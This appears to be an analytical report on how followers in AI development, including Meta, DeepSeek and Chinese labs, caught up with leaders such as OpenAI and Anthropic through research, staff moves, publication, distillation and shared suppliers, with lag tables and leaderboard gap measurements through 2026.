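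Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 on the same test, in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. Cloutier and colleagues reran older models on four tests of the period, covering school mathematics, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice questions, and scaled the scores so that the best was 100. Llama scored 86 and OpenAI's newer GPT-4o scored 95.5. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight Chinese model released in December 2024, scored 94.1. Since GPT-4o was not much more capable than GPT-4, these tests suggest that open-weight models may have needed closer to 21 months to match GPT-4.

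OpenAI spent most of this period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster, so the level of capability rivals had to match barely rose. The 12 to 21 months are therefore roughly how long followers need to catch up when the leader stops advancing. But OpenAI was still working on a different kind of model out of public view.

### o1 and DeepSeek R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a *reasoning model*, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward strengthens whatever worked. It did not publish the details of its method, so followers still had to find out what to reward. But the general direction was no secret. By mid-2024, according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering.

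DeepSeek published an answer in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took the base version of V3 and trained it on problems whose answers a computer can check. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning.
2. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code on test cases. Correct answers earn a reward, with a further reward for using the required format.
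3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the group, and adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on an answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems the model can already solve some of the time.

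DeepSeek trained this first version, R1-Zero, without showing it how to reason. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it more often checked and corrected its own work. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model in training learns to exploit such a judge's mistakes. That choice limited the method to subjects with checkable answers, and DeepSeek had no equally reliable reward for tasks such as writing.

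R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For R1, the team first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between more examples and reinforcement learning to improve its writing and general helpfulness. DeepSeek released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the model.

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. They used OpenAI's own figures for o1 because OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China.

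| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, contest programming | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider, editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 had caught up with o1 in contest mathematics and programming, four months after o1-preview and five weeks after the version of o1 in the table. It remained well behind on factual knowledge and code editing. On 24 January it tied with o1 and a Google model for first place in Chatbot Arena's ranking by blind votes, adjusted for the style of the answers.

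R1 was further behind on broader tests. Cloutier and colleagues found it 12.1 points behind o1 on a set that included Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of obscure expert questions. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The original R1 also did not fully catch up on WeirdML. OpenAI therefore had the basic method to itself for about four months, but its lead in general ability lasted longer.

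DeepSeek could move quickly because it already had a base model about as good as GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days of computing time in total. DeepSeek may also have had some unintended help from answers by OpenAI's models, which were in the web text it had collected.

This case is relevant to Yudkowsky's argument that a system with 19 of 20 crucial insights may be far less than 95% as good as one with all 20. DeepSeek's ordinary V3 model scored 39.2% on the AIME, and R1, built on the same base, scored about twice that. One missing method made a large difference, as he expected, but rivals found it within months.

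### The lags side by side

| Leader | Follower | Months after the leader's release | Months after the leader finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, trained by December 2020 | 7 | about 11 |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B, May 2022, weights for approved researchers | 23 | about 27 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024, open weights | 16 | 23 |
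| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1, January 2025, open weights, level in contest mathematics and programming | 4 | unknown |
| o1-preview | Updated R1, May 2025, open weights, level on a broader set of tests | 8.5 | unknown |

For GPT-3, the last column counts from when OpenAI could have published its paper. The date OpenAI finished o1 is not public, so that lead may have been months longer than it looked.

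Open-weight developers caught up faster each time, even though OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 and o1 than about GPT-3. The followers' growing budgets and experience evidently outweighed OpenAI's secrecy. But three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and o1's lead was of a different kind. To match GPT-3 or GPT-4, a follower had to pay for an enormous training run, whereas DeepSeek could add reasoning to a model it already had.

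The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, puts the widest gap on record at 9.8 months, between Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek V3. By that measure, open-weight models were never as far behind as the GPT-4 figures in the table suggest.

### What insiders predicted

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI recruited forecasters to estimate how the launch would affect the race between developers. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, they predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would slow the race. OpenAI didn't wait, so nobody can check this prediction directly, but it fits Cottier's finding that publicity did more than anything else to speed up GPT-3's followers. Cottier had also put a 70% chance on the leading developers publishing less in future, and OpenAI soon withheld GPT-4's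 methods, in line with his forecast.

The best-known prediction came from Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, who circulated a memo in early April 2023 arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an investor's word for a lasting defence against competitors. Fortune (2023) identified him as the author after the memo leaked. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

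Sernau was reacting to what hobbyists had done since the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March. Within weeks, they had it running on a laptop and were training their own versions for a few hundred dollars or less. They used *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a correction up to several thousand times smaller than a full update. People could share these corrections and build on one another's. Sernau concluded that thousands of tinkerers would improve small models faster than Google could retrain large ones. He expected open models to overtake OpenAI eventually unless it became more open, and he doubted that people would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

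He was right that technical secrets would not protect the leaders for long. Open-weight models matched GPT-4 in less than two years and o1 in less than one. By October 2025 the best of them trailed the frontier by an average of three months on Epoch AI's index.

Sernau was wrong about how close open models already were to ChatGPT. His memo described the best open models of April 2023 as "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". On tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran later, Llama 2 70B, a larger model that Meta released after the memo, scored 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models used in ChatGPT, scored 75.7. No open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo's score until July 2024. Sernau had relied largely on people's preferences between chat answers and on a comparison judged by GPT-4, a method he himself called suspect. A small model can learn ChatGPT's style from a fairly small number of example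 conversations without gaining its knowledge or its ability to solve problems.

He also misjudged who would catch up. Meta and DeepSeek did so with models of 405 and 671 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch, an approach he had called "the hard path" in the memo. He was partly right about size, because Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o with about a sixth of the parameters of Meta's largest model. But its developer had trained it on 18 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, which no hobbyist could have afforded. He had also named Meta as the one clear winner. That looked correct until 2025, when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick disappointed and Chinese companies became the main suppliers of strong open-weight models.

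The prediction that customers would not pay was the least accurate. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by more than $65 billion between May 2025, when it made its programming tool Claude Code generally available, and August 2026. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred its Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 may have scored higher on their own tests. They credited Anthropic's better tools and warned that developers can train models specifically for public tests. But free alternatives were also heavily used. According to the same review, Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

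## How followers catch up: staff moves, publication, distillation and shared suppliers

OpenAI withheld the method behind o1, yet rivals matched it in less than a year, partly through their own research. Followers also learn from people who change jobs, from published work, from the leader's products, from suppliers who serve both sides, and occasionally from theft. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that these channels narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. If two developers learn the same trick for halving the computation they need, the one with a tenth of the other's computing power still has a tenth. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) did together.

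### Staff moves

Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed and how to keep a large training run from collapsing. The best-known case is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. They knew how to build the best language model of the day, but they still had to raise money, rent chips and hire staff while OpenAI built GPT-4. Anthropic took three years to release a model clearly better than GPT-4. Experienced people can therefore create a new competitor at the frontier, but it takes them years.

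California law makes it easy for researchers to move between rival labs. Its courts will not enforce most contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor, so OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, cannot keep their researchers from leaving for each other. They can sue over stolen documents, but it is much harder to stop people from using what they remember. British law does allow reasonable non-compete clauses, and in 2025 former Google DeepMind staff described some that lasted up to a year. When the best models overtake one another within weeks, much of what a researcher knows will be out of date by the time a year-long clause ends.

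Elsewhere, developers mostly compete on pay. In mid-2025, after Llama 4 disappointed, Meta set up a new laboratory and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering a few of them more than $100 million. Epoch AI still considered the outcome open in April 2026. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November someone familiar with Moonshot was describing Meta's latest models as attractive to learn from. Meta had evidently recovered some ground, but it had also been buying huge numbers of chips, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from the new staff.

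Richer developers can also outbid followers for staff. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as the French developer Mistral, but others move the opposite way, especially from universities. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI therefore doubts that staff moves help poorer developers much more than rich ones. Staff moves probably do more to keep the richest developers level with one another, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have enough chips to use whatever a new recruit knows.

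### Publication, and knowing that something works

OpenAI built GPT-3 on the Transformer, a design that researchers at its competitor Google published in 2017. The publication described the Transformer's *attention* mechanism, which compares each piece of a text with all the others to determine which connections matter. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that every large language model now uses attention.

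The leaders have since published much less about their methods. OpenAI described GPT-3's design but not GPT-4's, and DeepMind at first withheld the code for AlphaFold 3. Chinese developers have become an important source of published methods instead. DeepSeek published the training algorithm behind R1 and a form of attention that needs less memory. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had made the calculations in attention about ten times less complex. American developers can read about such methods too, so publication now sometimes helps the leader catch up on efficiency.

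An open-weight release lets others inspect a model's design and retrain it, though it usually doesn't include the training data. The supply of such models depends on a few companies that often change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed at first and open versions of it "eventually". Alibaba was also showing signs of releasing less. The Chinese search company Baidu became more open, releasing the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and citing DeepSeek as a reason.

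Followers also benefit from just knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this to running a mile in under four minutes, which a second runner managed less than seven weeks after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less computation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1, a tenth of its rough guess for o1. Followers could commit staff and chips to reasoning because OpenAI had already taken the risk that the approach might fail.

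Cottier estimates that this knowledge saved followers about six months in the case of GPT-3. This is the best available estimate, but it rests on his judgement about a single case. A company that sells a model cannot keep such knowledge secret, because its customers can see what the model does.

But even a follower that understood the leader's new method on the day of release would have to train a model. Epoch AI assumes that this takes three months, during which the leader makes further progress. In practice, followers also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy the leaders' findings.

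### What distillation can and cannot transfer

Suppose a developer wants to improve its model's arithmetic and asks a stronger model to multiply 17 by 23. The stronger model is called the *teacher* and the weaker one the *student*. If the teacher outputs only "391", the student can learn little besides that one product. If the teacher writes out 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51 and 340 + 51 = 391, the student has a method to imitate. The developer trains the student by adjusting its parameters so that it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote, one word or symbol at a time. After thousands of varied examples, the student may be able to apply the method to multiplications it was never shown.

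Distillation originally meant something narrower. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes a 2015 method in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to all its possible answers. The student can therefore also learn which wrong answers the teacher gave relatively high probabilities. This requires access to the teacher's inner workings. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, developers use this method on their own models or on open models whose licences permit it. A competitor that can only ask a model questions has to train its own model on the text of the answers.

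The student doesn't receive the teacher's parameters, training data or training method. It learns little about subjects nobody asked the teacher about, and it copies the teacher's mistakes, such as an answer that 17 × 3 is 54. A small student also has less room for the teacher's knowledge. Epoch AI's figures show this for Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Active parameters are those that a model uses for each piece of text.

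| Model | Active parameters | AIME, contest mathematics | MATH, mostly easier problems | GPQA, doctoral-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 looks nearly as good as R1 on the easier mathematics problems, but it gets only about a third of R1's score on the AIME. A comparison on one favourable test can therefore make distillation look like a way to copy all of a model's abilities.

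Epoch AI looked for savings that would hold across many tests and concluded, from what it called patchy evidence, that distillation might reduce the computation a follower needs severalfold. It cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Olmo 3's developers also used other techniques, so distillation can account for only part of that saving. If distillation reduced the computation needed fourfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would get the results it would otherwise need 40% to achieve. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it.

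The teacher's answers are also only a starting point. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert, who writes Interconnects, explains that developers mainly use them to introduce a model to a new kind of task. One example is CritPt, a physics test on which American developers are far ahead. A follower could collect physics questions, get a frontier model's answers, and train on them first. It would then have to generate more examples, filter them, and train its model with a lot of reinforcement learning.

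### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told American lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in breach of its terms. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said it was highly confident about who was responsible.

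All three had concentrated on what Anthropic considered Claude's most distinctive skills, such as programming and using other software. DeepSeek had also asked Claude to grade answers, which could help with tasks such as writing, where a program cannot check the answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax was still collecting answers, and it redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A follower may wait months for a paper to appear or a new employee to arrive, but through distillation it could start learning from the leader's best released model the next day.

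The American government then took up the complaint. In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly Chinese groups of industrial-scale distillation campaigns, which he said let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

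On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of relying on distillation (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by the news site CyberScoop. They also alleged that distillation had allowed DeepSeek to understate the cost of training a model, which DeepSeek had put at $5.6 million.

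Two days later Anthropic made new accusations of distillation against seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Publicity and the first countermeasures had not ended the practice. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, had reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, CyberScoop reported. At that rate it would have matched the combined total of the three companies accused in February in less than a week. Anthropic also linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot.

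ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the agencies' advisory. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own work. The commerce ministry did not dispute that companies distil. It argued that developers everywhere do, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

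Chinese research papers independently confirm distillation from American models, though usually on a small scale. AsiaOne carried a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a typical case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

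### How much of the catching up distillation explains

An American official told Reuters, in a report republished by AsiaOne, that Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that a frontier model's answers are an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason, but far from the main source of Chinese progress.

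The number of exchanges measures how much a developer collected, not how much its model learned. According to Lambert, the sets of examples that developers use to introduce such skills have contained on the order of a million questions. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would be enough for an experiment or a small part of such a set, while MiniMax's 13 million are far more than a full set. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times as many as developers need to distil R1. Distillation could therefore have helped MiniMax a great deal and DeepSeek only a little.

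Lambert also thinks the effect is shrinking, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability. He adds that the best teacher is often a smaller model that suits the student, rather than the strongest one available. The timing of releases also counts against the view that Chinese developers mainly copy the latest American models. By his account, Claude Fable 5 arrived too late to have been a teacher for Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2, two of the strongest open-weight models of mid-2026.

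Other analysts credit efficiency. Burke argues that Chinese developers found cheaper methods because they had too few chips to waste. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. Efficiency is a good explanation of why the models are cheap, but it explains less about how they acquired their skills.

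The gains from efficiency and distillation also multiply, so it is hard to say which is the main cause. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power, but its own methods are three times as efficient and distillation saves it another factor of three. Together these make up a factor of nine, which brings the follower almost level. Losing either one would leave it three times worse off. An American official and a Chinese engineer could therefore each truthfully call their preferred explanation indispensable.

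US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to ABC News. A follower that only distilled a leader's models would have no obvious way to overtake it. But Chinese developers also do their own research, and Epoch AI notes that a follower that has caught up is better placed to overtake with its next idea.

### The crackdown

Anthropic responded by building systems to detect distillation, sharing what it found with other developers and cloud companies, and working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. OpenAI also tightened its safeguards. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted in May that the government's plans would worry Chinese laboratories much. By the autumn, however, the developers' own measures were having an effect.

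Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that Z.ai missed that date partly because distillation had become harder. This is the best evidence so far that distillation matters to a leading Chinese developer's schedule, though it comes from one anonymous source. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November instead. The company built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that claim is right, Z.ai could make progress through its own engineering while its larger model was late.

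Moonshot's work also slowed, and it turned to Google's and Meta's models, according to Constantin. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers had switched to Gemini. Google had ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index as recently as October, so the switch did not leave these developers with a much weaker model to distill.

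The crackdown has therefore not yet shown what would happen if Chinese developers lost access to every strong American model. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a post on another blog, Interconnected, predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot, both independent, fit this prediction so far.

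Developers can also train a model on another model's output without breaching any terms. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start training its own model, Inkling, to follow instructions. If Kimi had learned from Claude's output, some of Claude's behavior may have reached an American competitor through a Chinese model, and safeguards on Claude could not have stopped the transfer from Kimi to Inkling.

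### Shared suppliers

Competing AI developers buy from many of the same companies. Nvidia sells chips to most leading developers, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips for both Nvidia and Google. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic while competing with it. Anthropic also has a computing deal with SpaceX, whose AI division makes the rival model Grok. A better chip therefore reaches several competitors at about the same time, and a developer can keep one to itself only by designing it.

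By Epoch AI's test, a better chip does not narrow the gap if everyone gets it. But a follower that repeats the leader's work later can use newer and cheaper equipment. Cottier estimates that Meta's final training run to match GPT-3 cost about a seventh of what OpenAI had spent two years earlier. The follower saves this way only when repeating old work, not when racing to build the next model.

Cloud companies let followers use chips they could not buy or house themselves. According to The Business Times, Moonshot trains its models on computers it rents abroad, and it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if American rules cut off that supply completely. By late November, Asian data centres were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The American government, not the leading developer, is restricting this access, and the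 suppliers have good reason to keep selling to somebody.

Developers also share data suppliers, which hire people to write questions, check answers and build practice tasks. A supplier that has learned to make good programming exercises for one developer can make similar ones for another. Lambert says that good questions are often the hardest part of a training set to get, so this help could be valuable. Leading developers are aware of the risk. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers, in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved to stop working with it. But Interconnected points out that the business is easy to enter, and expects Chinese suppliers to meet Chinese demand. A leader therefore gains little by leaving one supplier if others can learn to do the same work.

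Finally, developers share tests. In Go and protein structure prediction, followers could see from a clear score how far behind they were. CritPt provides such a score for physics, so a developer that does badly on it knows where to direct its effort. But a public test does not show how to improve, and a developer can train for the questions without gaining much general ability. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be especially prone to this.

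### Theft

A competitor that stole a model's weights would get everything that distillation leaves out, including knowledge that nobody had asked the model about. It could also read the model's hidden reasoning and distil the model with full access to its probabilities. Bostrom remarked that a thief could carry an AI on a portable drive, and even Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models, would fit on one. The thief would still need many chips to serve the model to many users, and would not necessarily know how to build the next one.

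The known cases of theft have mostly involved technical secrets rather than model weights. In early 2023 an intruder got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and took details of its technology, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was involved with companies in China. Neither theft is known to have let a competitor catch up. This is only weak evidence that theft is unimportant, because a successful thief would keep quiet and the victim might never notice.

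### Which channels a secretive leader could shut

The table ranks the channels by how strong the evidence is that followers gain from them, which may differ from how much they gain.

| Channel | Evidence | Could a secretive leader shut it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication, and seeing that something works | Strong: dated copies of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaFold 2, GPT-3 and o1 | It can stop publishing, but others will not, and customers can see what its products do |
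| Distillation | Strong for small students, disputed for the best Chinese models | Yes, if it stops selling the model |
| Shared suppliers | Good for falling costs, thin for data and tests | Only by making its own chips and data |
| Staff moves | Individual cases, with no good measure of their effect | Partly, by paying more and telling fewer people |
| Theft | A few cases, none known to have closed a gap | Partly, though secrecy makes the secrets more valuable |

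Closing these channels could make catching up take much longer. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the follower needed about 7.4 months to catch a leader that had halted. If it could learn nothing from the leader, it would need 16 months to close the 8-point gap through its own research, at 0.5 points a month.

A developer that kept its best model for its own use would immediately stop competitors from distilling it or seeing what it could do. But the developer would give up the income from selling the model, which is why Christiano expected such developers to fall behind. It would also have to be well ahead of everyone still selling, or followers would learn from the next-best model, as Moonshot did when it turned to Google's and Meta's models.

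## Measured gaps between developers, 2025 to 2026

Three gaps often go by the same name: between the leading American companies, between closed and open-weight models, and between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI's ECI scores for spring 2026 cover all three on one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which is Chinese and open-weight, scored 151.6. The four American companies were thus within about 4 points of one another, while Kimi was nearly 8 points behind the leader. The open-weight and Chinese gaps overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

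### Among the leading American companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google repeatedly caught up with one another on the Artificial Analysis index. The last row of the table comes from *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

| Date in 2026 | Standing on the index |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
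| A few days later | The two level, after a change of tests |
| About 1 October | Google's Gemini 4 Argon level with GPT-6 Astra |
| 27 October | Anthropic first, with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 October | Google first, with Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 17 November | Anthropic first, with Claude Fable 5.2; OpenAI second |
| 8 December | Claude Fable 5.2 still first, with 65 points |

Google held first place for at most 20 days. Only a few developers trade the lead. In mid-September, new models from Meta and SpaceX's AI division still ranked near the top, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). By 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places.

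The winter before had been similar. On the ECI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro 154.2 in December, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 155.3 on 5 February. Google reached 156.6 two weeks later, and OpenAI 157.7 two weeks after that. Each increase was about one point, and the margin of error on a single model is several points, so nobody can be sure who led on a given day, but it is much clearer that no company was far ahead.

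*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) covers a longer period and many more companies. It uses ratings from Arena's blind votes for 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026. It includes only eight categories that had ratings throughout, among them programming, mathematics and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, over the twentieth by 61% and over the fiftieth by 66%.

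One company with many good models could fill the top ten by itself, so Raman and colleagues also counted companies. The number of companies within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, and the number within 200 points grew 1.4-fold. Some of this crowding would probably have happened even if no company had become better at catching up, because tenth place will be closer to the top when more companies enter models.

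A more direct test is whether a company improves most where it is furthest behind. Each time a company released a new model, the researchers compared its improvement in a category with its previous deficit to the best rival there. They fitted an equation of the form

improvement = a + b + 0.48 × deficit

where a is how much that company usually improves in the category, and b is how much companies in general improved in it that quarter. A deficit 10 points larger therefore went with 4.8 points more improvement. The estimate uses the 12 companies with enough releases, and the slope was positive for 10 of them. The standard error is about 0.12, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.7.

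Chance could produce a similar pattern, because a model that was unlucky in its votes looks further behind than it is, and its successor then seems to improve a lot. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that noise alone did not explain the result. The slope also stayed positive when they controlled for a model's overall strength, though it was steepest among weaker models. They do not claim that competition on the leaderboard caused the catching up, since they only observed what companies did.

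Even with a slope this large, a follower does not catch up with a leader that keeps improving. In a hypothetical example, if the leader gains 10 points a quarter and the follower gains 48% of its deficit, the deficit settles at about 21 points, where the follower also gains 10 points a quarter. If the leader speeds up to 20 points a quarter, the deficit doubles to 42, though the follower is still about six months behind. In the researchers' mathematical model, gaps shrink to zero if returns are also assumed to diminish, so that everyone's improvements get smaller over time.

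Arena ratings are also limited as evidence about the old forecast because voters judge single answers. Once several models answer ordinary questions well, voters may be unable to tell which is more capable. A 66% fall in the Arena margin doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in the difference on hard research or long programming tasks.

The ratings seem to matter to customers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the text that the researchers could match to a rating. Usage also spread across more developers, and a slight lead did not win any company the whole market, at least on this service. The effective number of developers, which gives little weight to developers with tiny shares, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

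### Closed and open-weight models

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the frontier since January, on average. It went through the period from 1 January to 28 May one day at a time:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available that day.
2. Find the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than it.
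3. Count the days since that date.

The lag is the average of these daily counts, and it depends heavily on what "significantly" means. Epoch AI repeatedly drew test results at random from its data and recalculated every score. If the open-weight model scored higher than an earlier leader in at least 5% of these trials, it counted as having caught up. Under a stricter rule that requires the open-weight model's score to be higher, the lag is six months.

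The strict and lenient rules can give different lags for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by the strict rule Kimi was at least five months behind at release. By the lenient rule it might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and its lag would then be counted from a later date. The lag also grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. If nobody had done so by the end of May, Kimi's strict lag would have passed six months.

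The average gap in points was 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other, which seems inconsistent with a four-month lag. The lenient rule explains part of the difference. OpenAI's scores also barely moved between August and November 2025, and when a follower reaches the level of such a plateau, the count of its lag starts only at the plateau's end.

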